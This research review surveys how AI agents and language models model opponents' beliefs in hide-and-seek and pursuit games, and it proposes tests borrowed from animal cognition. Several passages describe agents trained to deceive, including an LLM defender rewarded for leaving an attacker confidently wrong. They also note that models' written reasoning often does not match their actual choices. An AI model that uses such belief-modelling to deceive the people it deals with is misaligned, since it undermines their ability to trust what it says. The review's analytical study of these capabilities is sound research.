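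where b0(j) is the collection of samples from agent j's belief, code(i) is agent i's summary of its own history, and E is an average over games. The agent needs the other's history only during training.

In history A of the shelter game, the pursuer assigns 0.9 to L, so ten samples from its belief would typically be nine Ls and one R. If the evader predicts that the pursuer assigns 0.9 to L, the loss on these samples is −(9 ln 0.9 + ln 0.1), or about 3.3. The loss is about 6.9 if it predicts 0.5 and about 20.8 if it predicts 0.1. Training therefore pushes the evader's estimate towards the pursuer's actual belief, even when that belief is false.

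The game with the tiger and two doors, in which player 2 hears only whether the tiger growled, shows why one sample is not enough. A single sample from player 1's belief is equally likely to be either door, whether or not the tiger growled, so player 2 learns the same prediction for both cases. With ten samples the cases differ, because all ten are the same door after a growl, but after silence this happens only about once in 500 games.

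The model first draws a hidden variable, which can stand for "player 1 is sure it is on the left" or "player 1 is sure it is on the right". It then draws all ten samples given that variable. This lets player 2 represent that player 1 is certain without knowing what player 1 is certain of.

Moreno and colleagues trained player 2 to guess whether player 1 would open a door or keep listening. Agents that learned from ten samples solved the task, but those that learned from one sample failed badly. The same happened in a version with a third player, which had to predict player 2 from a second-order belief.

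The tiger game tests whether the belief model is accurate, but player 2 could succeed without one by using the rule "if there was a growl, player 1 will open a door", much as an evader can use a line-of-sight rule. Moreno and colleagues blocked this shortcut by giving player 2's policy only the samples from its belief model. An ordinary agent that heard the growl directly would not need such a model.

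### Results by order of belief

They also tested their agents in Running with Scissors, in which two players walk around a grid collecting rocks, papers and scissors. Each player sees only a small area around itself and does not know what the other has collected. At the end, the players' scores depend on what each holds, following the rules of rock-paper-scissors. A good player works out what its opponent is collecting and gathers whatever beats it.

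In this game, a zeroth-order belief is about what each player holds in their collection, and a first-order belief is about what the opponent thinks each player holds. Neither is about a player's location, which a pursuer needs to know.

Moreno and colleagues compared four types of agent. Two had belief models, one with only zeroth-order beliefs and the other with first-order beliefs as well. A third had the same networks, trained only on reward. The fourth predicted its opponent's next observations and actions. Both types with belief models clearly scored higher than the other two. When the two types with belief models played in the same group, the agents with first-order beliefs scored higher on average over eight training runs.

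The first-order agents also had more training data. To predict an opponent's belief, they ran the opponent's history through their own zeroth-order model, and they trained that model on these histories too, while agents with only zeroth-order beliefs learned only from their own games. The extra training might have made the first-order agents better at judging what their opponents held, even if they made no use of what their opponents believed.

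One experiment counts against this explanation. When the first-order agents learned from one sample instead of ten, they no longer outscored the zeroth-order agents and may have done slightly worse. They still had the extra histories, so those alone do not explain the original advantage, which seems to have depended on how well the agents could represent their opponents' beliefs.

This is the best evidence in this group of studies that a first-order belief can improve an agent's play. But the policy received the code from which the model produces its predictions, not the predictions themselves, so learning to predict beliefs might only have made that code a better summary of the game. Moreno and colleagues did not change an agent's estimate of its opponent's belief during play to see whether the agent would collect something different, or compare games in which the opponent's belief was true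 with games in which it was false.

The computation this approach requires grows as (nK)^l for n players, K samples and beliefs of order l, which limits the order of beliefs it can handle. With two players and ten samples, each further order multiplies the computation by 20.

### Rewarding agents for predicting beliefs

Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents partly for predicting beliefs. They warn that an agent trained only to succeed at a task may find a shortcut that needs no theory of mind, so they built in the ability to predict beliefs and tested whether it helped. They call a belief about another's belief "second-order", which is first-order in this report's terms.

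In their deception task, two cooperating agents and an adversary move around a plane with two landmarks, one of which is the target. The cooperating agents receive a signal that lets them work out which landmark is the target. They score well if one of them is close to the target and the adversary is far from it. The adversary has to find the target by watching them, so an agent that goes straight to the target reveals it.

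Each agent's network contains a layer that states its beliefs, including which landmark it thinks is the target. During training, an agent also predicts the contents of this layer in the others. Its reward is

r = r_task + λ r_belief,

where r_belief is minus the average error of those predictions and λ sets how much they count. The table gives average scores over five training runs.

| Agents rewarded for predicting others' beliefs | Cooperating agents' score | Adversary's score |
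|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| Cooperating agents | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| Adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Whichever side received the extra reward did better. The cooperating agents sometimes swapped landmarks, which could confuse an adversary trying to tell which of them was at the target. When the adversary had the extra reward, it moved to a landmark more quickly.

An agent can raise r_belief by predicting the others' beliefs better or by making those beliefs easier to predict. Oguntola and colleagues intended both, but making beliefs easier to predict does not always help with deception. If a cooperating agent stays at the target until the adversary is sure that it is the target, the adversary's belief becomes very predictable but also correct. Only the task reward discourages this.

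The scores also don't show that the adversary held more false beliefs. Its belief layer gives its estimate of which landmark is the target, so Oguntola and colleagues could have counted how often that estimate was wrong, but they report only scores and descriptions of the agents' movements. They call the results preliminary. A useful control would reward agents for predicting belief layers taken from other games. If that helped as much, the benefit would come from the additional reward rather than from predicting beliefs.

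In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) found a similar problem with scores when testing language models in a game with hidden impostors. Ratings based on wins reflected how well players detected impostors but did not reflect the impostors' deception at all. Mirakhor recommends directly measuring how well players model each other's hidden information.

Some later work makes the opponent's belief the target of training. *Playing Along* (2026) trains a language model to protect secrets from an attacker in conversation. The defender earns one reward for judging the attacker's beliefs accurately and another for fooling it. Fooling the attacker counts only if it ends the conversation confident of a wrong answer and has learned no new true information. This measures deception much more directly than distance to a landmark does.

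*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends a family of methods in which an agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on how its opponent will play later. Its method tries to influence the opponent's beliefs, whereas earlier ones tried to influence the parameters of the opponent's policy. Its designers describe it as a first step.

*Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025) is closer to pursuit, although its agent plans rather than learns. A defender guards a line on a grid, with one sensor for the intruder's horizontal position and another for its vertical position. If the intruder makes an unexpected horizontal move, the defender's belief becomes wrong. In one example, even accurate readings from the horizontal sensor failed to correct it, because the defender interpreted them using a false assumption about how the intruder moves. The intruder's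 planner exploits these errors in the defender's belief.

### What removing a model can show

Researchers can test an agent's built-in model of its opponent by removing the model before training, as La Gatta and colleagues did, or by blanking its output afterwards, as Petran and Edelkamp did. Removing the model before training measures everything it contributes, including any help with learning. Blanking its output tests whether the trained agent depends on it, but also gives the agent an input it has never seen.

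Suppose an evader in the shelter game has a built-in estimate of b and moves whenever the estimate is above 0.5. Setting the estimate to zero makes it stay in both histories. Its survival rate falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in history A but doesn't change in history B, where it should stay anyway. An experimenter who tested only history B would wrongly conclude that the evader ignores its estimate.

A better test would swap the estimates between the two histories, as Prakash and colleagues swapped language models' activity between stories. An evader that uses its estimate should then stay in A and move in B. The evader has encountered both values before, and the swap is much easier than in a language model because the designers know where the estimate is. Petran and Edelkamp could have run this test by giving their agent the heatmap from another game.

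A successful swap would show that the evader uses the estimate, but not that the estimate represents the pursuer's belief. As with a probe, researchers would need to check the module's output in unfamiliar histories, in case that output encodes only whether the pursuer had a clear view.

### Why ordinary agents are a separate question

Designers train most of these opponent models with information that an agent learning only from rewards would lack, so success with a built-in model does not show that such an agent would learn one.

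| Method | What it predicts | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| SHADOW | Position | The opponent's true position |
| Kalanther and colleagues | Type | Games labelled with the evader's level |
| Petran and Edelkamp | Goal | Where the opponent went |
| Moreno and colleagues | Beliefs | The opponent's observations and actions |
| Oguntola and colleagues | Beliefs | The contents of the opponent's belief layer |

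An ordinary evader's only feedback is whether it survived. To acquire a first-order belief, it would have to discover that what the pursuer has seen matters, without any examples of the pursuer's beliefs to learn from. Agents can develop some representations of others without a built-in model. Mon-Williams and colleagues found that agents in a cooking task came to represent their partners' abilities, but those abilities visibly affected how fast the cooking went.

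The gain from adding a model might even suggest that ordinary agents do not learn one, since agents that already had one should gain little from a second. Moreno and colleagues' agents that trained only on reward had the same networks as those with belief models but scored lower. Petran and Edelkamp's results are a reason for caution here too, because a model can help an agent to train even if the agent then makes little use of the predictions. A lack of any gain would be equally ambiguous, because the ordinary agent might already have learned to model beliefs, or the game might not reward it for doing so.

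Researchers could still use agents with built-in opponent models to check the tests they apply to ordinary agents. Before using a probe or a false-belief test on an ordinary evader, they could try it on an evader known to use a first-order belief. If the test failed to detect that belief, a negative result from the ordinary evader would be little evidence that it lacks one.

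## Language models playing hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

Researchers can program a pursuer whose belief they can read at every step, instead of building an evader with a known first-order belief. Xie and colleagues did this for language models in October 2026. They could compare the pursuer's belief with what the model thought it was, and also give the model the true belief to see whether it played better.

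### A game with two hiding places

In each round, the two players choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker gets +1 if the choices match and −1 if they differ, and the hider gets the opposite. A match lasts 50 rounds, and Xie and colleagues ran 20 matches for each main combination of model, role and opponent. The model receives the rules and the result of every earlier round, but is not told what kind of opponent it faces. A player that chooses by tossing a coin scores zero on average, as in matching pennies.

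Three of the opponents follow simple habits. One chooses at random with a fixed bias, one learns which place has paid off, and one repeats a choice that won and switches after a loss. The others are k-ToM agents, where ToM stands for theory of mind and k counts the layers of reasoning about the other player. *Reading wild minds*, in which primates of seven species played against such programs, describes the two simplest:

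- ToM0 tracks how often the other player has recently chosen each place, and assumes that this changes slowly.
- ToM1 assumes that the other player is a ToM0 agent trying to predict it.

If a hider has mostly gone left, a ToM0 seeker expects it to go left again and tends to search there. A ToM1 seeker looks at its own past searches. If it has mostly searched left, it expects the hider to have noticed and to go right. A ToM2 seeker estimates whether the hider is ToM0 or ToM1. *The Social Bayesian Brain*, an earlier study with human players, chose hide-and-seek partly because deeper reasoners should do better in it, which is not true of every game.

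In every round, the program records b, the probability that the opponent assigns to the model choosing a particular place, such as left, and q, the probability that the opponent will choose that place itself. A seeker tries to match the model's choice, so a seeker with a higher b also has a higher q, but the two numbers differ. For example, a seeker with a b of 0.6 for left might search there three times out of four. ToM0's b is a zeroth-order belief, so a hider's estimate of it is a first-order belief.

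Xie and colleagues could therefore score a model's payoff, its predictions of q and its reports of b separately. Separate scores matter because a player can win without predicting accurately. If q is 0.75, a hider that predicts 0.51 and one that predicts 0.75 both go right, so they win equally often. But the 0.51 prediction has a squared error of 0.058, almost as high as the 0.063 for a player that always answers 0.5. The researchers measured payoffs in live matches and tested predictions on recorded ones, where a model's answer could not change what happened next.

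### Better play without better beliefs

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 9,600 decisions from matches against six of these opponents. The label for each decision was the choice that would have won the round, so the training gave the model no direct information about beliefs or probabilities. As seeker against ToM2, the model lost by an average of 13.5 points a match before training and won by an average of 2.3 afterwards. As hider, it lost by an average of 14.4 points before training and 1.2 afterwards. Each average is over 20 matches.

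These gains are large, but they only bring the model's score to about zero. For a player that tosses coins, the average score over 20 matches has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so both final scores are consistent with random play. The training may have made the model less predictable without making it better at predicting ToM2. When the trained model hid from GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, it still lost by an average of 14.7 points.

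Another version, trained by reinforcement learning, scored +38.3 as seeker and +33.4 as hider, out of a possible 50, against the opponent that repeats wins and switches after losses. Against ToM2, it scored +1.0 as seeker and +0.5 as hider. A player can beat the first opponent with a rule based on the previous round alone, so the high scores do not require a model of anyone's belief.

To test beliefs directly, the researchers asked a version of Qwen for b in every round of six recorded ten-round matches. This version had learned from the same matches to write down its expectations before choosing. Its reports had a mean squared error of 0.0161, higher than the 0.0105 from always answering 0.5. Further training that included b among the targets lowered the error only to about 0.015.

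The constant guess is hard to beat because the opponents rarely held strong beliefs in such short matches. Their b was typically about 0.1 from 0.5, while Qwen's reports were typically about 0.13 from b. The size of the gap is also very uncertain, because the six matches include only one for each combination of role and ToM opponent.

Training on q itself worked much better, at least when the prompt gave the opponent's type and parameter settings. On 60 new matches, training reduced the prediction error from 0.081 to 0.010, while the constant guess had an error of 0.059. The prompt included the type and settings both before and after training, so the drop measures the effect of training. On another 60 matches, removing them from the prompt raised the trained model's error from 0.012 to 0.052.

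Xie and colleagues then continued the training in two ways, either always including the opponent's details or leaving them out of half the examples. On matches without the details, the error was 0.034 after the mixed training and 0.049 after the training that always included them. Predictions improved for ToM1 and ToM2 but got worse for ToM0, and the ToM2 predictions were still not clearly better than the constant guess.

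### Giving a model the opponent's true belief

In the most useful experiment, GPT-5.4 received different values of b, predicted the opponent's move and chose its own. Across 54 decisions from only six matches, the model made the best choice 36 times (66.7%) with its own estimate of b and 52 times (96.3%) with the true value.

The researchers also gave the model values of b from other matches. Its expected score was 0.30 points per round higher with the true values, so it was responding to the value of b and not just to the presence of a number in the prompt. This test uses the same idea as swapping an evader's estimates between histories A and B, except that the researchers changed the prompt instead of the model's internal activity.

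An agent can use the supplied belief by following a simple rule. A hider can go where the seeker does not expect it to be, and a seeker can search where the hider does not expect it to look. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5.4 can use a belief it is given, but does not show that it can infer one.

GPT-5.4 seems to have trouble working out b. Over 24 other matches, its reports of b had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for the constant guess. Asking it to report b before predicting q did not clearly improve its predictions. It could do the calculation itself, since its predictions of q were nearly perfect in 52 of 54 decisions when it had the opponent's exact rules and kept its own running record.

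The histories also contained enough information to estimate q more accurately. A predictor that Xie and colleagues trained on other matches had an error of 0.019 for q, while GPT-5.4 had an error of 0.059 with the same observations. The comparison is not quite fair, since GPT-5.4 had no such training. Still, the main difficulty was probably working out from the moves what kind of learner the opponent was.

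A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to how it chose its move. In one set of matches, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B wrote down the opponent's likely move, its own best reply and then its final choice. As seeker, it chose its stated best reply in all 1,000 decisions, but that reply followed from its prediction of the opponent's move in only 394. Writing out such steps raised GPT-5.4's score as hider against ToM2 by 9.0 points a match over 20 matches, but the gain as seeker was small enough to be chance. GPT-5.4 played these live matches with its extended reasoning switched off, so the results may understate its ability.

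### Results from other models

Newer models have appeared since GPT-5.4, but no published study seems to have given them the same belief tests. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranks newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by who wins at ten games such as poker. Game researchers and enthusiasts rated how much each game requires reasoning about beliefs, and the study uses these ratings to build a skill profile for each model. A model could score well on the belief part of the profile by winning at poker without reasoning about beliefs.

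The evidence for GPT-5 looks more favourable. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people and language models played rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. GPT-5 scored higher than people at every level. Its scores rose as the programs became more sophisticated, while people's fell slightly. Among the strategies the researchers tested, the one that best fit GPT-5's choices involved reasoning about the opponent's reasoning.

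A good fit shows which candidate strategy most resembles GPT-5's play, but GPT-5 may have used a strategy not among them. A program that reasons at a fixed level also leaves patterns in its moves, which a player could exploit without modelling its beliefs. Sohail and colleagues estimated how often each player adapted correctly to its opponent's level, but players who did so more often did not score significantly higher. Unlike Xie and colleagues, they did not ask the models what the opponent believed and check the answers.

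In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) asked three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters for their beliefs in five games with hidden information. At every decision, each model chose an action, then answered a separate question about the opponent's hidden state without seeing the action it had chosen. When the models had no memory of earlier play, their answers misplaced an average of 25% to 29% of the probability relative to the correct belief. Their actions were best responses to their own stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% by chance.

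In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where good play varies with the situation, the model always made the same choice. The models' stated beliefs were zeroth-order, about things like the opponent's cards. If a model's actions barely depend on its stated beliefs about the cards, they may depend just as little on its stated beliefs about an opponent's beliefs.

### Predictable hiders

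A hider can also lose because it is easy to predict. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models, which are trained only to continue text, with aligned versions further trained to follow instructions and behave safely. The models hid from a seeker that knew their exact probabilities for each hiding place and always searched the most likely one. A perfectly random hider would have escaped about 86% of the time.

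| Llama 3.1 model | Escapes, 8 billion parameters | Escapes, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 66.9% | 75.5% |
| Aligned by Meta | 43.5% | 31.0% |
| Best other aligned version | 40.9% | 53.1% |

No real seeker would know these probabilities, so the figures measure how exploitable the models are, not how often an ordinary seeker would find them. This exploitability may help explain the heavy losses in Xie and colleagues' game, because ToM opponents learn from patterns in the other player's moves.

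Newer models have the same weakness. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models. When asked to pick one of two letters with given unequal probabilities, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely letter every time, even when its probability was only two thirds. When the probabilities were equal and the models could see their earlier choices, five of the six switched letters on at least 80% of turns, a pattern that is also easy to exploit.

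Foster also had them play matching pennies with unequal prizes. In all 20 of the replies he read for one role, Haiku worked out the right mixture and then argued for a single choice. A tool that supplied random numbers fixed much of this. An opponent that had studied Haiku's or Luna's choices could no longer clearly profit from them, but could still profit from Gemini's. Gemini used the tool every time when the prizes were balanced, but only 38% of the time when one prize was much larger.

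A model may not need the tool. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a model prompted to write a random string and derive its choice from it had an average score close to zero at rock-paper-scissors against programs designed to exploit patterns. Thinking harder about the opponent can have the opposite effect. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), a slightly different description of matching pennies led models to reason about what each player expected the other to do, and their choices became erratic.

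A hider that uses a random string, like the princess in the dark room, does not need to model the seeker's beliefs. A hider that estimates those beliefs perfectly may still be predictable to a seeker that reasons one level deeper. To measure belief modelling, an experimenter should therefore compare a model's payoff with both a random player's payoff and the model's own payoff before training.

### Hiding a king

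*InfoChess* (Murphy, 2026) presents a board game in which players try to hide their kings and no pieces are captured. Each side has 25 turns. On each turn, a player moves a piece, moves the king and then assigns a probability to each square where the opponent's king might be. The score for the turn is the probability assigned to the correct square. Every piece reveals the squares around it to its player, rooks and bishops also reveal squares along lines, and pawns block the opponent's view.

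The players were programs rather than language models. Murphy trained a network on 10,000 games to estimate where the enemy king was and which squares the opponent could see. Programs that used the estimate of the king's location to choose where to scout scored higher. Programs that moved their own king to the square the opponent was least likely to see reduced the opponent's score. An agent trained by reinforcement learning beat all of these programs.

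The program that did best against the learned agent used its estimate of the enemy king's position but moved its own king at random. It did worse against this agent when it also deliberately hid its king. Murphy suggests this was because hiding made the king's movements less random, which the learned agent could exploit.

Knowing what the opponent can see is different from knowing what it believes. If the opponent saw the king a moment ago, and the king can now step to either of two hidden squares, the opponent may think one much more likely, perhaps because the king usually retreats that way. A program that estimates only visibility treats the two squares alike, while one that models the opponent's belief would choose the less expected square.

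InfoChess would suit a program of that kind, though Murphy did not test one. Each player must state a belief about the enemy king every turn, so a researcher could ask the hiding side to predict its opponent's belief and score the prediction, as Xie and colleagues did with b.

### Confident captures of the wrong piece

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) used a chess variant in which players can secretly transfer royal status to another piece, and capturing the royal piece wins the game. On each turn, a language model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal.

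Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given more than a 50% chance of being royal, and only one of them was royal. Four other configurations of Gemini and GPT models were right 14% to 50% of the time, but each made only 8 to 24 such captures.

A piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be the one a player is protecting, so a model that ignores this will be overconfident about its captures. The task was also very hard. After the early turns, none of the predictors Joshi tried, including one with access to the hidden state of the game, reliably beat assigning equal probability to every piece. The result is therefore better evidence of overconfidence than of a failure to find available clues, since a model that could not tell which piece was royal should have spread its probabilities widely.

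The model could also win with a wrong belief. In one game, it gave two pieces 70% and 20% probabilities of being royal, captured a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because the third was the royal one. As in Kingston and colleagues' games, the belief was about a hidden fact, not the opponent's mind, so tracking that fact well would have shown only a zeroth-order belief.

### From two choices to a map

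The game of Xie and colleagues leaves out the difference between histories A and B, because both players see every earlier choice. The opponent can be wrong about what the model will do next, but the model never has to work out what the opponent saw. An evader among walls has to work this out before it can estimate a pursuer's belief, and this was the hardest step for the networks of Michelson and colleagues to learn.

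With two free choices, the size of b also hardly matters, because a hider only needs to know which place the seeker thinks more likely. A cost for moving would change this. In the shelter game, suppose moving from L to R reduces the evader's chance of survival by c. The evader survives with probability 1 − b if it stays and b − c if it moves, so it should move only if

b > (1 + c)/2.

If c is 0.3, the threshold is 0.65. An evader can then tell whether to move if it has a good estimate of b, but not if it knows only that the pursuer favours L.

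A pursuer on a map assigns a probability to every place, but its next belief may depend on more than those probabilities. Even in the two-choice game, Xie and colleagues constructed opponents that had the same b but updated it differently after the same move. An evader that plans several steps ahead would need to estimate how the pursuer learns as well as what it currently believes. The evader's movements also affect what it can find out. Similarly, in *Orchestrating Level-$K$ Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, the pursuers' choice of policy changes what they can see later.

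A language model on a map also has to perceive the scene and move through it. A hider in *AgentGarten* sees only images, so it could understand the seeker perfectly and still lose because it misjudged a gap. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), one language model for each team assigns roles and targets, and separate controllers move the agents. A similar setup could let an experimenter test a language model's choice of shelter without depending on its ability to steer.

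Supplying the true belief would also work on a map. An experimenter could program a pursuer that keeps a probability for each hiding place, then run a language-model evader through histories A and B, with and without those probabilities in the prompt. If the evader chose well only with them, it would have trouble inferring the belief. If it chose badly both times, it would also have trouble using the belief. If it chose well without them, the experimenter would still have to check that it wasn't just following a line-of-sight rule, by testing it on histories where the pursuer misses several moves or learns of one by radio.

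## The tests compared on one evader

No published study seems to have used choice tests, changes of opponent and edits to internal activity on the same agent. The evader with two shelters is simple enough to work through all three on paper, using made-up numbers for illustration.

The evader is in L in both history A and history B, but the pursuer assigns L a probability b of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B. The evader should therefore move in A and stay in B. Of the four kinds of evader, only the one with the line-of-sight rule and the one that models beliefs do this.

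### History C

History C begins like A, with the pursuer watching the evader cross to L. Then someone plays a recording of footsteps in R. Both agents hear it, and it stops before the evader has to choose. Suppose the pursuer's program treats this noise as 27 times likelier if the evader is in R than if it is in L. By Bayes' rule, the pursuer's odds for L change from 9 to 1 to

9/1 × 1/27 = 1/3.

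Odds of 1 to 3 correspond to a probability of 0.25, so the evader now survives with probability 0.75 if it stays and 0.25 if it moves. The pursuer saw the whole crossing and still ended up with a false belief. An evader that moves whenever the pursuer saw the crossing would move in this history, even though staying is better.

The noise has to be strong evidence that the evader is in R to separate the two. If it were only three times as likely when the evader is in R as when it isn't, b would be 0.75 and the evader should still move.

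Staying is correct in both B and C, so an evader that never moves survives 58% of the time if the three histories are equally common. An experimenter can correct for this with a control in which the same recording plays while a fan beside the pursuer drowns it out. The pursuer's b stays at 0.9, so the evader should move. An evader that stays put whenever it hears footsteps in R, whether or not the pursuer hears them, also fails this control.

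### Longer rules and new combinations

The rule "move if the pursuer saw the crossing, unless it then heard a noise from R" passes A, B, C and the control. It fails with the weaker noise, because it makes the evader stay when b is 0.75. Adding a clause about loudness would fix that. But three independent weak noises are equivalent to one strong one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27), so the rule would also need a clause about the number of noises.

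Experimental designs for animals have had the same difficulty. Lurz proposed an experiment in which a subordinate chimpanzee learns that a dominant ignores fake orange bananas, and separately that a red screen makes yellow objects look orange. The subordinate should then take a real yellow banana from behind the red screen. Buckner showed that a chimpanzee could do this without thinking about how anything looks to the dominant, by treating "yellow object behind a red screen" and "orange object in the open" as situations that lead to the same behaviour.

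Success on many untrained combinations is harder to explain in this way than success on any single design. Suppose the pursuer can get five kinds of evidence: a view of the crossing, a noise, a radio report, footprints and a door left ajar. If each can point to L, point to R or be absent, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. An experimenter could train the evader on 60 of them and test it on 20 others, half of which call for moving. An evader that only memorised the 60 and guessed on the rest would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts.

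However, trained networks respond to a new case much as they did to similar ones, rather than guessing, and that response will often be correct. The 20 combinations should therefore include some whose closest match in training calls for the opposite choice. A perfect score could still come from a long rule that happens to cover all 20, but only by luck, because training never rewarded the evader for its choices in those cases.

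Ravens, which hide food and steal from one another's hiding places, have passed a small test of this kind. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, taught each bird to find food by looking through a peephole into the next room. The birds then hid food while a peephole was open and a loudspeaker next door played raven sounds. None of them had ever seen another raven at a peephole. The nine ravens finished hiding their food sooner, and returned less often to improve their hiding places, than when they could hear ravens but the peepholes were shut. They behaved in much the same way when other ravens could watch them through a window.

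That result is about seeing, which is simpler than belief. As a group, the ravens also did not reliably hide food outside the peephole's field of view, so whatever they inferred was fairly coarse.

An experimenter can also let the subject learn from its own experience what a barrier does. Karg and colleagues showed chimpanzees two box lids, one of which they could see through when it was open. When the lids were closed, both looked opaque to the chimpanzee, but a person on the other side could still see through one and would pull the food away. The chimpanzees chose the truly opaque box about 56% of the time, a small but statistically significant preference. In an earlier experiment with masks, chimpanzees' own experience did not affect whether they followed a person's gaze.

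The equivalent test for an evader would use a new kind of glass. The evader would first stand behind the glass itself, and the experimenter would then put it between the pursuer and the crossing. Success would show that the evader had not learned what the glass does by watching pursuers. But Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, points out that a chimpanzee that has worn opaque goggles may have learned only that their wearer can't do things. An evader could likewise pass the test by learning only that agents behind the glass are harmless, without representing what they see or believe.

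### One estimate or several habits

The philosopher Elliott Sober suggested testing whether an animal's successes on different tasks are linked, a proposal that Andrews describes and criticises. In experiments by Melis and colleagues, chimpanzees stealing food from a person preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one and a silent trapdoor to a noisy one. Sober would give each animal both tasks close together. If the animal works out whether the person will notice, success at one task should make success at the other more likely, whereas two unconnected habits would produce no such link.

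This test is easy to run on a large number of trained evaders. Suppose researchers train 100 networks from different random starting points, and 60 pass on histories that vary what the pursuer saw, while 50 pass on histories that vary what it heard. About 30 networks should pass both if the two skills are unconnected, but as many as 50 could if both skills depend on an estimate of b. Some networks train better than others, which would also raise the number, so the researchers would need to check whether success was equally linked to an unrelated skill, such as finding a way through a maze.

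Andrews objects that behaviour rules can be connected too. An animal might group being seen with being heard because both lead to detection, and detection need not involve a mind, since litmus paper detects acid. A link between the two skills would therefore not show that the evader connects them by representing a belief.

### Changing the pursuer

The pursuer's beliefs depend on both the evidence it gets and how it handles that evidence. An experimenter can therefore keep the history the same and replace the pursuer with one that handles evidence differently.

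One replacement loses its record of the last ten seconds, including the crossing. In history A, it remembers only that the evader entered R, so b falls back to 0.1 and the evader should stay. Another replacement ignores noises, so in history C its b remains at 0.9 and the evader should move.

An evader could not know any of this when it first meets the new pursuer. It would have to watch the pursuer do another task, such as looking for a hidden ball, or play practice games. An evader with the line-of-sight rule keeps moving in A until practice teaches it otherwise. One that models beliefs can adapt sooner, but only if it can revise its model of how pursuers update their beliefs. Training against a single kind of pursuer might build that pursuer's way of updating into the network's weights. The evader would then hold a mistaken first-order belief and move in A, so an evader that models beliefs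 could still fail this test.

Buckner, drawing on Heyes and Dickinson, suggests a more drastic change for animals, in which a cue's usual meaning is reversed and only the food in a competitor's line of gaze is safe to take. The equivalent here is a contrary pursuer, which searches L with probability 1 − b. The evader gets practice against it in histories A and B only, then plays history C. The pursuer now searches L with probability 0.75 in C, so the evader should move. An evader with a separate estimate of b has to relearn only how the pursuer acts on its belief, and can apply that to C at once. One that has stored a response to each history has had no reason to change its response to C, so it stays. However, an evader could also pass the test by reversing every choice it used to make.

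### Looking inside the evader

Van der Vaart and Verbrugge (2008), in *Agent-based Models for Animal Cognition*, argued that simulated animals could help settle these disputes, because researchers control everything the animals have learned and can inspect their internal representations. They contrasted a rule that acts directly on what the agent sees, such as hiding food whenever another agent is visible, with one that first infers that an agent facing this way can see. Their agents ran on if-then rules, which are easier to read than neural networks. In their prototype, grazing agents evolved to hide from predators, but never to hide only from predators facing them. The extra condition about facing could arise only through mutation, and a random condition usually made a rule worse.

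For an evader with a neural network, the internal test combines a probe with an intervention:

1. Researchers train a linear probe for b, with weights w and output b̂, on the evader's hidden state h just before each choice. The training histories vary only what the pursuer saw.
2. They score the probe separately within groups of games that share the evader's position and the pursuer's view of the last crossing. For example, the evader may be in L after an unseen crossing, with b at 0.1 because the pursuer last saw it in R, or at 0.9 because the pursuer last saw it in L.
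3. They apply the same probe, without retraining it, to history C.
4. They copy the component that the probe reads from history B into history A.

The second step controls for position and line of sight, so the probe fails on an evader that stores only those two facts. The third step checks whether the evader combines different kinds of evidence. In history C, a probe trained on sights alone should still read about 0.9 if the evader stores sights and noises separately, but about 0.25 if it holds a single estimate of b.

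The copying uses

h′ = h(A) + w (w · h(B) − w · h(A)) / (w · w),

which gives the state from history A the value of b̂ from history B and changes nothing else that the probe can read. An evader that uses this estimate should now stay in A. The real pursuer still assigns 0.9 to L, so the edit lowers the evader's chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.1. Edits of the same size in random directions should not have this effect so reliably.

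Without the second step, the line-of-sight evader would also pass, because copying its record of the view from B would make it stay. Copying from C instead of B is a useful further check because the pursuer had a clear view in both A and C.

The table assumes that the evaders have had enough experience with each changed pursuer to know how it behaves, except in entries that mention practice in particular histories. The reactive evader and the one that remembers positions lack the information to tell these cases apart, so they choose as they do in history A.

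| Test | Correct or predicted choice | Reactive | Remembers the pursuer's position | Line-of-sight rule | Models beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History A | Move | No preference | No preference | Move | Move |
| History B | Stay | Same as in A | Same as in A | Stay | Stay |
| History C | Stay | Same as in A | Same as in A | Move | Stay |
| C, with the noise drowned out for the pursuer | Move | Same as in A | Same as in A | Move | Move |
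| A, with a pursuer that forgets the crossing | Stay | Same as in A | Same as in A | Move, unless retrained | Stay, if its model of the pursuer can change |
| C, after practice with the contrary pursuer in A and B | Move | Same as in A | Same as in A | Stay | Move |
| A, with the estimate of b copied from B | Stay | No change | No change | Move | Stay |

### What each test needs

The tests differ in what the experimenter has to know, and each can give a false result.

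| Test | What a pass counts against | What the experimenter must know | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories A and B | Reacting to the present scene, or tracking only position | What the pursuer could see | A line-of-sight rule passes |
| History C and its control | A rule based only on the view of the crossing | How the pursuer weighs the noise | An evader that models beliefs fails if it misjudges the noise |
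| Untrained combinations | A stored list of trained cases | The full training record, and b for each combination | New cases may resemble old ones |
| Changed pursuer | Responses fitted to one pursuer | The new pursuer's program | Practice may teach a new rule, or the evader's belief model may be fixed |
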